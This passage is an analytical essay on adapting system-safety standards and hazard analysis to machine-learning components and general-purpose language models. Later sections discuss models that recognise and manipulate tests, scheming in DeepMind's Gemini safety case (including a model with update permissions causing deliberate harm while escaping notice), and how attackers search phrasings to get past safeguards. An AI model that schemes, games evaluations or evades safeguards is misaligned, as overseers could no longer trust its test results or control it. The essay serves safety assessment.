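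Industries also use different tests of acceptable risk, and TR 5469 lists two among its abbreviations. ALARP requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, while GAMAB, from French railways, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. A new sign reader could pass GAMAB by matching an older system's safety and still fail ALARP if a cheap second camera would make it safer.

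The claim that suppliers serve several industries is partly true. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) explains that manufacturers can reuse components developed under IEC 61508 in different sectors, often after an outside body has assessed them. The Bureau of Indian Standards lists widely used machine-learning tools, such as PyTorch and TensorRT, that aren't specific to any industry. In Hawkins' example, the developers start with a network used in an autonomous truck and train it further for the new vehicle. Once they have done so, they can't rely on the truck's test results.

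A common standard would save less work for suppliers that serve several industries if every authority insisted on its own assessment. An aviation regulator approves equipment before passengers rely on it, while a designated official accepts the risk of a US weapon system. Carmakers can buy a certificate from a private body, but they must also satisfy governments. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that China released a mandatory national safety standard for these systems in August.

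Authorities can agree on a common standard when they have reason to. According to Yicai Global's *China Shapes First Global Rulebook for Self-Driving Cars*, a United Nations forum approved a global regulation on automated driving in June 2026. China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed it together. It sets minimum requirements for safety management, testing and governance over a vehicle's life. Developing it took years and more than 20 intensive meetings, even though it covers only one industry. Getting carmakers, airlines and armies to accept the same evidence would presumably take longer.

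These objections don't rule out shared checks of data and training, but they limit what the checks can show. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to trace data requirements to safety requirements, which depend on the vehicle. The 80 metres for the stop-sign detector come from assumptions about the car's speed and brakes. A vehicle braking at a constant rate a from speed v stops in v²/2a, which is about 80 metres at 79 km/h and a gentle 3 metres per second squared. A factory truck braking equally hard from 10 km/h stops in just over a metre. A data set containing only nearby signs could therefore be complete for the truck but lack the distant signs that the car must detect to stop safely.

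A carmaker could therefore reuse the factory's records of where each image came from, who checked its label and how the developers separated training from test data. It could also reuse the count of images in each condition, if both defined conditions such as "heavy rain" the same way. The carmaker would still have to decide whether those conditions match its roads and whether the measured miss rate is low enough. A common standard could require the same checks and records from every industry, but each industry would have to set its own pass mark.

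### A shared core with an annex for each industry

Several organisations are already moving towards this arrangement. 付 reports that China is leading 29 general international AI standards and coordinating 49 for particular industries, under a system called "1+N". The new ISO 8800 series will put general requirements in one part and requirements for specific methods in others, although the whole series applies only to road vehicles.

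IEC 61508 is a better test of the idea because industries have had decades to adapt it. IEC classifies it as a basic safety publication, which committees in particular fields can build on. ISO 26262 adapted it for cars and IEC 62061 for machinery. Engineers in both fields now use a safety life cycle, distinguish random hardware failures from design faults, and require more work where the risk is greater.

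ISO 26262 changed some of the common terms in IEC 61508. It left damage to property and the environment out of the definition of harm, and limited hazards to those caused by malfunctions. It also replaced the four SILs with four ASILs that don't correspond to them one for one.

IEC 61508 mainly describes a protective system added to a machine, such as a sensor that stops a press when somebody reaches into it. A car's steering is part of the machine and also keeps it safe, so the standard's scheme fits it badly. That justified a different way of assigning grades, but it didn't require a narrower definition of harm.

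A new core should therefore let industries add harms and causes but not remove them, and it should require developers to report their test results along with any grade. A factory and a carmaker can both use the result "no misses in 3,000 encounters in dry daylight", but the other's grade is of little use to either. Reusable components still exist despite the split between SILs and ASILs, so incompatible grades don't prevent all sharing, but a buyer has to know what the grades are based on.

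The annexes would contain each industry's severity scale, permitted failure rates and typical operating conditions, and name the authority that accepts the risk. They could also add requirements specific to one industry, such as protecting a military data set from enemy tampering. If an annex could replace the core's data checks, suppliers would soon face separate standards again.

### Using car-safety methods on military vehicles

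The US military has considered a version of this compromise. DeLuca and Vega report that the military's working group drafted questions for standards bodies about whether they could write a Defense Department annex to an existing standard, or combine several documents with a handbook. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* takes a similar approach on a smaller scale, applying the car standard's measures and analyses to military electrical and electronic systems. Pentagon policy on modular, open designs encourages this kind of borrowing.

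ISO 26262 is much more specific than MIL-STD-882E about how to deal with each grade of risk. An engineer working on a sign reader for an army truck could use ISO 26262's methods for detecting a failed camera or memory chip, and cite the results as evidence in the military hazard log.

Borrowing the ASIL grade along with the methods would be dangerous. If the driverless army truck spends less than 1% of its operating time on public roads, where the signs are, its exposure rating could be E2, giving a score of 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, or ASIL B. Under MIL-STD-882E the index would still be 1, the strictest, because a missed sign can kill somebody and nobody is monitoring the truck. A program that did only the work for ASIL B would do less than the military standard is meant to ensure.

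Property damage causes an even larger mismatch. If the empty truck misses a sign at night and destroys a $12 million radar without hurting anyone, MIL-STD-882E rates the mishap as Catastrophic, while ISO 26262 assigns no ASIL because no person was at risk. Fuel leaks and hydraulic failures also need methods other than ISO 26262, since they aren't electrical or electronic problems.

The borrowed methods also don't fill the machine-learning gap in MIL-STD-882E, because ISO 26262 has no requirements for training data. A program could show that the truck's computer almost never fails even though its network was never trained on dust-covered signs. The Army would also need the data requirements in ISO/PAS 8800, with conditions that suit its own vehicles. It could then use the criticality index to set the amount of work and the car standards to choose the methods.

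## Whether the method works for general-purpose AI models

A stop-sign detector is built for one task, so its developers can list the signs, speeds and weather it has to handle. A large language model has no single intended use when its developer finishes training it. An aircraft workshop might use it to write up mechanics' notes, and a school might use the same model to mark essays.

System safety begins with a system's intended function and its operational design domain, the conditions it is meant to operate in. A general-purpose model has neither until somebody deploys it. An analyst needs the function to say what would count as a failure, and the conditions to estimate how often a dangerous situation will come up. Some researchers would therefore wait until a model has a particular use and analyse that use. AI developers and the European Union also assess the model itself, by testing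 what it can do.

### Starting from a use

Khlaaf argues that AI risk assessment has gone wrong by auditing the general properties of models. A general-purpose model has too many possible applications to assess them all, so each intended use needs its own risk assessment. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular type of aircraft against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

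Khlaaf proposes building on MIL-STD-882E with a fixed set of headings for describing how people will use an AI system. The headings cover the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as race or disability), and the assets at stake. The analyst has to consider every heading, even those that seem irrelevant. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin-cancer classifier misses cancers on darker skin because the training images include too little of it. In the workshop, an analyst considering the heading for people might notice that some mechanics read English as a second language.

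These headings help to find hazards but not to rate them. Khlaaf leaves the likelihood of harm outside the paper's scope, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, apply the argument to defence. They object to using capability evaluations, which test what a model can do on general tasks, as evidence that the model is fit for gathering intelligence or finding targets. The objection is hard to answer, because a model could score 95% on an engineering exam and still give mechanics the wrong torque for a propeller bolt, and the exam score wouldn't show how often it makes such errors.

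### A hazard analysis of a code-writing model

Khlaaf had already tried the military method on a language model while working at OpenAI. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) analysed Codex, a model that wrote computer code. The framework kept four severity categories but added harms that text can cause.

| Severity | Main harms |
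|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death, permanent total disability, "direct harm", loss of a system |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability; manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; serious errors affecting many people |
| Major (3) | Injury, or serious errors affecting a few people |
| Minor (4) | Injury or error with no long-term harm |

The wording needs more work. Khlaaf and colleagues define "direct harm" to include emotional injury and property damage, so a literal reading of the table would rate a single abusive message that makes somebody suffer as Catastrophic. Most analysts would presumably not read it that literally, but they might disagree about which harms count as Catastrophic.

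The team combined severity with the military standard's probability levels, from Frequent (A) to Improbable (E). In one case, a programmer's code already contains a bug, the model continues the code with more defects, and the finished software exposes its users' private data. The team rated this 2B, Critical and Probable, which in its scheme means stopping operations and correcting the problem immediately. With code-checking tools, better documentation and training to block malicious suggestions, the probability drops one level, making the rating 2C, and upper management may accept the risk.

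Another row concerns people who use Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems. The team rated it 1E because Codex could write only short, tightly specified pieces of code. That reason applied only to Codex at the time, so each stronger model would need a new rating. The team then changed the rating to 3E to account for controls such as a limit on the number of requests. Such a limit might make it harder to finish a weapon, but it wouldn't make the weapon less deadly, so the severity shouldn't have changed. The change had no practical effect, since both ratings are acceptable after a management review.

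Khlaaf and colleagues couldn't always put numbers on probability, because a model like Codex was too new. They based their estimates partly on tests of its abilities, which showed, for example, that Codex did well with two or three interacting variables but struggled with four. They also say it is an open question how large a reduction each control brings, so the improvement from 2B to 2C is a judgement rather than a measurement. Khlaaf's later paper adds that the 2022 analysis doesn't make clear how to repeat the process across many applications.

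The team tested the model's abilities before assessing the risks, and acknowledged that this order may seem counter-intuitive. So even an analysis of a particular product required testing the model.

### Dangers that come with the model

If a model can guide somebody with an undergraduate science degree through making a nerve agent, it has that ability whether a workshop uses it for notes or a school uses it for essays. Neither customer's hazard analysis is likely to mention nerve agents, since each could reasonably consider them irrelevant to its own use. Only the developer can assess the danger before release. Thieves could also copy the weights and run the model without any customer's restrictions, and the developer may use the model in its own laboratories before it has any customers.

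Khlaaf and Myers West reply that misuse is an old problem, familiar from nuclear technology and computer crime, and that a broad capability isn't a hazard in the engineering sense because it has no context. But they accept that systematic safety thinking can make capability evaluations more useful.

Tests of a model and analyses of its use can find different harms, and recognizing this resolves much of the disagreement. If a model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, no use of it carries that danger, so one good set of tests covers the workshop, the school and every other customer. But passing those tests doesn't make the model safe for any particular job. Only an analysis of how the workshop uses the model can find a problem like the wrong torque.

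### Developers' frameworks and the European code

Several AI developers have written frameworks that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and for AI that could automate or greatly speed up research. At the lower weapons threshold, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risk that remains after its safeguards and on whether the benefits justify that risk.

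The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives model providers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The provider identifies these risks, writes scenarios for them, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has explained how its work fits the code.

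The chapter applies to models, not to the systems that contain them, but under it providers should still consider what software others might foreseeably build the model into, and report how they expect people to use it. This is the closest the code comes to an operational design domain.

Both documents have rough equivalents for the main terms of system safety.

| System safety | Anthropic's policy | EU code |
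|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A dangerous capability or use, with an account of how it could cause harm | A systemic risk, with scenarios |
| Severity | Catastrophic harm only | An estimate in words or numbers |
| Probability | An argument about how likely harm is after safeguards | An estimate in words or numbers |
| Acceptable risk | Risk that the benefits justify | Risk within tiers that the provider defines by capability, with a safety margin |
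| Acceptance authority | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The provider |

MIL-STD-882E classes a single death as Catastrophic. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, so a crash that killed 200 airline passengers would normally fall outside it. Anthropic has other policies for lesser harms, but the workshop can't treat a favourable risk report under this one as evidence about aircraft maintenance.

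A more serious difference is who accepts the risk. Under the military standard, that official works for the buyer, while the maker of a general-purpose AI model accepts the risk of its own product. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers under the EU code choose how much risk is acceptable but must set their criteria in advance, which keeps them from relaxing the limits just before a release.

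The code also requires each provider to assign four responsibilities, according to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission report: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This division gives somebody in the company the job of challenging the people who own the risk, although they may all still depend on the same product for their salaries.

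Khlaaf and Myers West think such arrangements let technologists decide how many deaths society should tolerate. They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, that technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave the decision to others. Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of one death per 10,000 people per year. Neither Anthropic's policy nor the EU code sets a limit of that kind, so two companies could follow the code carefully and accept quite different risks.

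Anthropic has also changed what it promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, arguing that a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones in the lead. If overall risk from AI is high, Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk. If this argument plays a major role, the board and an oversight trust must also approve.

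French railways' GAMAB rule also compares a new system with existing ones, but passengers and regulators have accepted the existing trains. Nobody outside the AI companies has clearly accepted the risk from competing models, so the comparison gives much weaker support for proceeding.

### Misuse, missing records and tests that a model may recognise

The equivalents in the table work least well for probability, because an average failure rate is a poor guide when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards against helping with weapons. Testers who try 3,000 phrasings at random have about a 74% chance of finding none that work, and by the rule of three they could correctly report a rate below 1 in 1,000. An attacker whose program tries 50,000 phrasings has a better than 99% chance of finding one, and can then reuse it or pass it on.

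The aircraft-detecting camera doesn't pose this problem, because glider pilots don't look for the angle from which the network will miss them. Anthropic's policy instead uses the test of whether attackers could get round the safeguards "reliably" and "sustainably". That is a better test, but the result depends on the attackers' skill and on how quickly the company notices them, and a severity and probability matrix includes neither.

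Some of the harms, such as a pandemic caused by a language model, have also never happened, so analysts can't estimate their probability from past cases. New aircraft have no accident record either, but engineers can estimate their risk by combining measured failure rates for the parts. The EU code accepts "unlikely" as an estimate of probability, though one analyst could use the word to mean 1% and another to mean one in a million.

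Published tests don't fill the gap. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 collections of AI safety tests and found that 81% covered only known risks chosen in advance, and 79% scored safety as pass or fail without considering severity. A pass-or-fail test counts a rude reply and a working recipe for a nerve agent as one failure each. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, couldn't rule out that most leading models belonged in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risks. That result is a reason for more safeguards, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

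The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can always rule out sabotage, partly because AI may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing". If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, 3,000 clean results support no claim about its ordinary work, and running more of the same tests would not help. The developer would instead have to monitor the model's real work, limit what it can access, or show that it lacks the ability to do serious damage.

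### A safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In a published safety case, Google DeepMind tried to show that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm through scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. It then used tests to argue that Gemini didn't have both.

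Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), praises the clear argument and the decision to publish the tests. But the reviewers couldn't find the basic information a safety engineer would expect. The case didn't define severe harm or specify whether "the model" included the tools, memory and safeguards around it. It covered "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

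DeepMind also published no hazard analysis with the case and no rating of how critical the system was. The reviewers assessed this themselves using the three factors in the car standard ISO 26262. They judged severity high and controllability uncertain, and thought exposure could be high if staff used the model on products such as Android and Search. These ratings suggested a highly critical system, which would need much stronger evidence than one that could cause only minor inconvenience.

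The reviewers then looked for ways to cause severe harm without stealth. Two software failures caused large losses even though nobody hid anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

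The Knight Capital incident doesn't quite meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. The CrowdStrike incident does, and one example is enough to refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind could reply that these were accidents and that its case was about deliberate scheming. But a model with permission to release updates could do the same damage on purpose, and would need to escape notice only once. The answer again depends on how the model is used, specifically on what it has permission to do.

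The review doesn't show that Gemini was dangerous. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so a hazard analysis may exist that they never saw, and they couldn't tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* takes an approach closer to ordinary safety engineering. Its worked example starts from two hazardous events, a model helping with weapons of mass destruction and a model deceiving its developers about its aims. It then builds a risk assessment and a basic safety argument around them.

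### One model, two maintenance jobs

The aircraft workshop could use its language model in two ways. In one, a mechanic describes a finished job, the model drafts a note for the maintenance record, and the mechanic reads and signs the note. In the other, the model uses a fault report and the manual to write instructions that the mechanic follows. The table rates both uses under MIL-STD-882E.

| | Drafting notes | Issuing instructions |
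|---|---|---|
| Example of a hazard | The note records an inspection that nobody did | The instructions give too low a torque for the propeller bolts |
| Worst mishap | The propeller comes off in flight | The propeller comes off in flight |
| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Who could catch the error | The mechanic who did the job | An independent inspector, if the workshop has one |
| Control category | Influential | Semi-Autonomous, or Redundant Fault Tolerant with enough independent checks |
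| Software criticality index | 3 | 1, or 2 with the checks |

The control categories suit software that runs equipment or warns an operator, so Semi-Autonomous is only the closest match for written instructions. An analyst who expected mechanics to sign notes without reading them might choose a stricter category for the notes.

The index matters in practice because the workshop rents the model over the internet. The workshop could do the work for index 3 on its own note-writing system. The work for index 1 also covers the design and code, and the workshop can't see the model's weights or training data, so it would have to record a High risk. The workshop could therefore reasonably use the model for notes and refuse to use it for instructions.

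Suppose the workshop wants the instructions anyway, and the model gives a wrong torque in one job in 1,000. At 5,000 jobs a year, that is five wrong instructions. An inspector who catches nine out of ten would let one through every two years. A short conventional program could do better on this error by comparing each torque with the table in the manual and blocking any mismatch. But the workshop would still need the model to work out the right job from a badly written fault report, and the program wouldn't detect a wrong choice.

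Testing has so far focused on models rather than on uses like the workshop's. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, notes that much of the research concerns models, although people use the applications built on them. The National Academies report that Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind found the same imbalance in a review of current practice and recommended broader assessments, citing aerospace safety engineering.

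Singal (2026) reports in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that the British standards body now offers commercial assurance schemes for language model performance and product risk management. A certificate for a model's performance would help the workshop only if the tests resembled its own jobs.

Each model update restarts the workshop's own test, as retraining does for the aircraft-detecting camera. At 5,000 jobs a year, the workshop would need more than seven months to complete the 3,000 error-free jobs needed to support a rate below one wrong torque in 1,000. If the developer replaces the model every six months, the workshop will never finish the test on live jobs. It would need a contract that keeps one version available for longer, or a stock of old fault reports with known answers to run through each new version before any mechanic sees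 the results.
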